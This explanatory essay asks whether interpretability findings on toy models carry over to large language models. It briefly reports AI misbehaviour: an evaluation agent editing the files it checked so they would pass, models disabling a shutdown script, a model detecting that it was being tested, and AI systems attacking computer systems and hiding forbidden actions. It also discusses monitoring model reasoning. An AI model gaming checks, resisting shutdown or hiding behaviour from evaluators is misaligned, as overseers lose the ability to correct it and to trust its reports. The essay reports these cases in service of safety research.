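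MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, plus 51 that they missed. It usually took less than half an hour to evaluate an agent's project, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so a second reviewer might have caught some of the 51. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

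## What an explained toy model shows about other models

A two-layer transformer that completes "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" has little practical use, so researchers study such models mainly to learn about larger ones. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Researchers can understand a small model completely, which would show that complete understanding is possible and what it takes.
2. The mechanisms they find in small models also occur in larger ones.
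3. The techniques and habits they learn on small models also work on larger ones.

Explaining a toy model can teach researchers how to find mechanisms, and it can reveal mechanisms that larger models share, but either can happen without the other. Even if larger models used entirely different mechanisms, practice on toy models might make researchers better at finding them. And an incomplete explanation, such as the standard account of induction, can still describe something that larger models do.

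### Understanding a small model completely

Researchers still struggle to explain networks far smaller than the one-layer models Elhage and colleagues studied, if the explanation has to meet a stricter standard than theirs. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. By comparison, the embedding table alone in Nanda's smallest toy language model has about 25 million parameters. The largest *AlgZoo* network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into one with 432 and have not fully understood it.

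ARC views an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of its loss, made by reasoning about the weights without running the network on examples. In practice, ARC usually estimates accuracy, which is closely related. Before doing any analysis, someone could estimate that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time. That estimate is legitimate but very crude, so ARC has two ways to measure how good an estimate is.

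One test is to compare an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights with an estimate from sampling. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 1,000 random inputs typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate from the weights should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Since an estimate for a single network could be close by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many noisy versions.

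The other measure, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences in an explanation, in bits. A check that had a 1 in 2 chance of coming out as it did adds one bit, and a check with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. Any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation is also added. ARC says a network is fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

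### A network with ten parameters

ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network for this task is recurrent, meaning that it reads the numbers one at a time and updates its hidden neurons, of which it has two, after each.

Suppose x₀ is positive. After some rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged, the two neurons end up with these values:

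n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀)

n₂ = ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

In the trained network, p is between 0 and 1 and r is at least 1. The first neuron supports the answer "x₀ is smaller" and the second supports "x₁ is smaller". The difference between the two logits is

D = B·n₂ − A·n₁

where A and B are positive, and the network chooses x₁ when D is positive. The table uses invented weights (p = 0.5, r = 1.5, A = B = 1) and x₀ = 4.

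| x₁ | n₁ | n₂ | D | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | x₁ |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | x₁ |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | x₀ |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | −6 | x₀ |

When only one neuron is active, as in the top and bottom rows, the signs of the weights guarantee the right answer. When both are active:

D = (Ap + Br)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁

This has the right sign for every input only if Ap + Br equals A + B. Here both sums are 2. If r were 1.52, Ap + Br would be 2.02, and the network would wrongly choose x₁ when x₁ is 4.02. The case where x₀ is negative works the same way, using the other two hidden weights.

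In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the mistakes lie in two thin slivers beside the line x₀ = x₁, one for positive numbers and one for negative. If the coefficients differ by a fraction ε, each sliver has an angle of about ε/2 radians. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction on the graph equally likely, so:

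error rate ≈ 2 × (ε/2) / 2π = ε / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. An equally accurate estimate from sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs, and a sample of 10,000 would probably have contained one mistake or none.

The explanation involves about 40 bits of surprise: 14 from checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 from comparing coefficients where only one neuron is active, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation needed to find the network, since training probably had to bring those coefficients close together. ARC did not measure the optimisation directly, so "full understanding" is partly a judgement even here. The analysis passes another test, because ARC used it to write weights by hand that are right 100% of the time, with p and r both equal to 1.

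### From 32 parameters to 432

The analysis above checks each region of the graph separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, which handles lists of three, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The resulting estimate roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but was again able to improve on it by hand, raising accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%.

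The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking every region is no longer practical, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One neuron stores the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. The two always add up to the running maximum. On the list 3, 7, 5, for example, the first goes 0, 3, 7 and the second goes 3, 4, 0. Three more neurons compare the latest number with a running maximum, and two of these leave one recent number out of that maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

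ARC built a network by hand that uses this idea for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, so it can't be a copy of what the trained network does with 16. Most of the other 11 trained neurons have dense connections that ARC could not match to the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors are larger for the more complex ones.

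One of several readers who took up the problem set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. On these inputs, the hidden state follows a spiral whose angle indicates the position of the answer. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does. When ARC asked for an accuracy estimate based on this, the reader worked out how to combine many of the network's steps into a single matrix, given which neurons are active, but was unsure whether this met the request. Another difficulty is that the simplified lists leave out the other eight numbers, which must cause the network's normal errors if it is perfect without them.

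ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) then announced at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The contest began with networks of about 590,000 weights, so the number of weights isn't the main obstacle. Random weights have predictable statistics and no learned structure. Hilton compares the estimation result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, handling training, to be much harder.

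Researchers want to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights more accurately than sampling can because this could help with safety. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scheme in which a detector flags catastrophic outputs and developers train the model on inputs chosen to provoke them. If one input in a billion caused a catastrophe, sampling would almost certainly miss it, but a good estimate from the weights might not.

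In August 2026, ARC still presented the small networks as an open problem. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton called them "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

These results count against the general premise that researchers can understand small models completely, but much less against explanations of single behaviours. An explanation can be right about what every important part does and still give a poor accuracy estimate, because small approximation errors add up. ARC's standard also doesn't require an explanation that a person could follow, and ARC says its approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability". But language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand a large language model completely will first have to understand networks like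 these.

Even in a one-layer toy language model, the strongest direct connection from a token can favour the wrong continuation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and an MLP. The team rewrote it as a list of direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and logits. The model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the strongest direct connection from the last token, "IN", favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

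Someone reading the weights can find a strong connection that serves no purpose. It exists because thousands of tokens share a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so training can't adjust each connection independently. Other parts of the model outweigh the resulting error. The team could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output while raising the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the connections that helped the model's predictions still outnumbered its original parameters. Understanding all of them would be a huge task, although a better choice of features might reduce the number.

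### Mechanisms that recur

Universality is the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms. Induction heads are its best example. Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the repeated-token test in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with at least two layers, these heads formed during a short period early in training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no such jump, but it did appear in a one-layer model modified so that it could form them.

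In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues also removed the induction heads and found that most of this ability disappeared. For the largest models, they relied mainly on timing, and other changes could have happened in the same period. They showed most clearly that the behaviour recurs across models, but it is still uncertain whether the two-head mechanism does too.

Later work found that larger models also use heads other than induction heads to copy text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues describe a separate set of heads that copy whole words. An ordinary induction head would copy "Dursley" one token at a time, while these heads attend to the end of a word and carry over its meaning. They also help translate single words. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have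 copied exactly. Someone who knew only the toy model's mechanism would have expected copying to fail, but would not have expected a paraphrase.

Induction heads may also matter less in large models than the timing suggested. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 language models that were learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on heads that pass on a representation of the task, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so the toy mechanism might sometimes develop into a different one.

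Much smaller networks also provide evidence against a single shared mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that combine permutations and described the family of solutions these networks can learn. But which of those solutions a network learned, and in what order, varied with its random starting weights. The dispute over clock and pizza began with a similar claim about addition. In ordinary language models, Franco and colleagues found that indirect object circuits grouped by name order in one model and by wording in another, so even the important distinctions between prompts can change from model to model.

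There is stronger evidence that models share general mechanisms than that they share the details. A wide range of models attend to an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. It is harder to predict which heads do this, what other information they use, and what takes over when they fail. An explained toy model is therefore a good source of hypotheses about a larger model, but researchers still have to test them on the larger model.

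Pessimistic conclusions drawn from one model can also fail to hold for others. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the model's architecture. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model is given later architectural improvements, with its size and training data unchanged. He calls his broader claim about modern networks a working hypothesis.

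Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, give some independent support for this optimism in language models. They chose single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the optimism is justified, the confusing connections in a model with a very narrow residual stream may be a poor guide to how readable a large model is.

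### Techniques and habits that carry over

Nanda now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team says that the habits of interpretability research have been more useful on large models than most of its specialised techniques. These habits include considering several hypotheses, looking for evidence that would rule some out, and changing one thing at a time. The team sees little difference between designing a careful activation patching experiment and finding the right small edit to a prompt.

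One of its examples uses only edits to prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it was told that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion over two conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation. When the researchers added a sentence giving shutdown priority, the model always complied. The two prompts resemble a contrast pair, and the researchers did not need to look at the model's activations. Another group found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted with this fix.

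Simple interventions on activations have also worked on larger models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in its existing tests, but that it often detected that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this vector from its activations during the tests. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting the vector might have directly caused some of this increase if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, though Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this subtraction.

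Other parts of the toy-model approach have carried over less well. Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Circuit methods usually explain the choice of one token, but an AI agent may write thousands of tokens, use tools and respond to the results before doing anything worrying. Each sampled token also adds randomness. Google DeepMind says most existing techniques work poorly on such behaviour. It no longer assumes that looking inside a model is more rigorous than studying its outputs, because either can mislead.

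The team therefore leaves toy models, and even GPT-2 small, off its list of settings likely to produce useful results. It worries that researchers will spend their time on "weird quirks that will not generalise". It does not rule out such projects, but wants a more convincing reason for them.

Other results are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that closely resembles Nanda's procedure. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers, "A" and "B", so that each answer was a single token. They then wrote a second version of each question in which the user first expresses a harmful intention. Accuracy fell from 100% on the original questions to 48.1% on the second version.

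The researchers tested several explanations and traced the errors to attention. Features that detect harm affect the keys, a refusal feature affects the queries, and together they stop certain heads from attending to the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy. The split between queries and keys that Elhage and colleagues worked out on tiny models was therefore useful in a commercial model. Anthropic describes the findings as preliminary, and the researchers chose a behaviour that is unusually easy to measure. Gao and colleagues had another modest success when they predicted attacks from sparse circuits and then used them on dense models.

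This premise has the most practical support of the three, but mainly for the simplest techniques and for habits that researchers could also learn elsewhere. For example, they might learn to design careful contrasts just as well by studying a large model from the start.

### Whether to aim for complete explanations

Google DeepMind no longer has near-complete reverse engineering of networks as its main goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes a more modest hope of "picking up 90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time", alongside other safety methods. By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team recommended what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

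Its main reason is that researchers can easily fool themselves without such a task. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

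The team also thinks complete explanations are so hard because networks combine some clear structure, which determines the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics that also improve performance. Nearly all of the field's successes have come from the clear structure. The docstring circuit fits this view, since its main route is readable but the circuit scores poorly when tested alone. The team wants to find out how much researchers can do without explaining the heuristics, and prefers work likely to be useful within about ten years.

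Four days later, Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and several explanations may still fit. A proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding the model's internals would matter most for a model that behaves well only because it is hiding its aims, since its outputs might look the same as those of a trustworthy one.

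Gao also argues that if developers know only that a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working on future models. Knowing why it works gives them a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. Google DeepMind's example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 arguably supports both sides. Subtracting a vector was enough to make the tests usable again, but nobody knows whether the same method will work on the next model.

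Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but thinks complete explanation can provide it. For example, researchers can measure whether a circuit survives causal scrubbing, or whether a written description of a feature can replace its activations. He says every existing method scores zero on the strongest of these measures, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually raise the standard. He points to progress from the indirect object circuit, with 26 whole attention heads, to sparse circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours of similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable rather than explaining existing ones.

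Small models are central to Gao's plan. He hopes that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns that would make it easier to build an interpretable GPT-2. The plan depends heavily on universality, and the evidence above suggests that general patterns will carry over better than details. One reader wanted to start even smaller and fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

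Another reader doubted that the goal makes sense, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to explain only the part that bears on one question, a researcher would have to rule out that some other part of the model overturns the answer. Self-repair and negative heads show how easily another part can do this. If Gao would settle for explanations that are only more robust than the alternatives, the reader saw little reason to distinguish this goal from the pragmatic one. The reader still wanted the work to continue, because it might produce new tools and is more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

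Critics of the pragmatic position argue that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before devising them. Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do. So the two sides mostly disagree about how many people should work on each approach, and neither has good evidence on that.

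Anthropic's interpretability team, which grew out of the work on tiny transformers, has since become more pragmatic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, says that the team had mainly tried to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research on how models think and generalise.

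Part of the reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely, but Lindsey also stresses that the safety work has become urgent. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a model's reasoning, the method that explained Gemini's behaviour around shutdown, may therefore become less reliable.

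The team has had more success with translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

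Researchers could not have developed this technique on a toy language model, because it uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. A copy of a two-layer transformer could not write a useful description.
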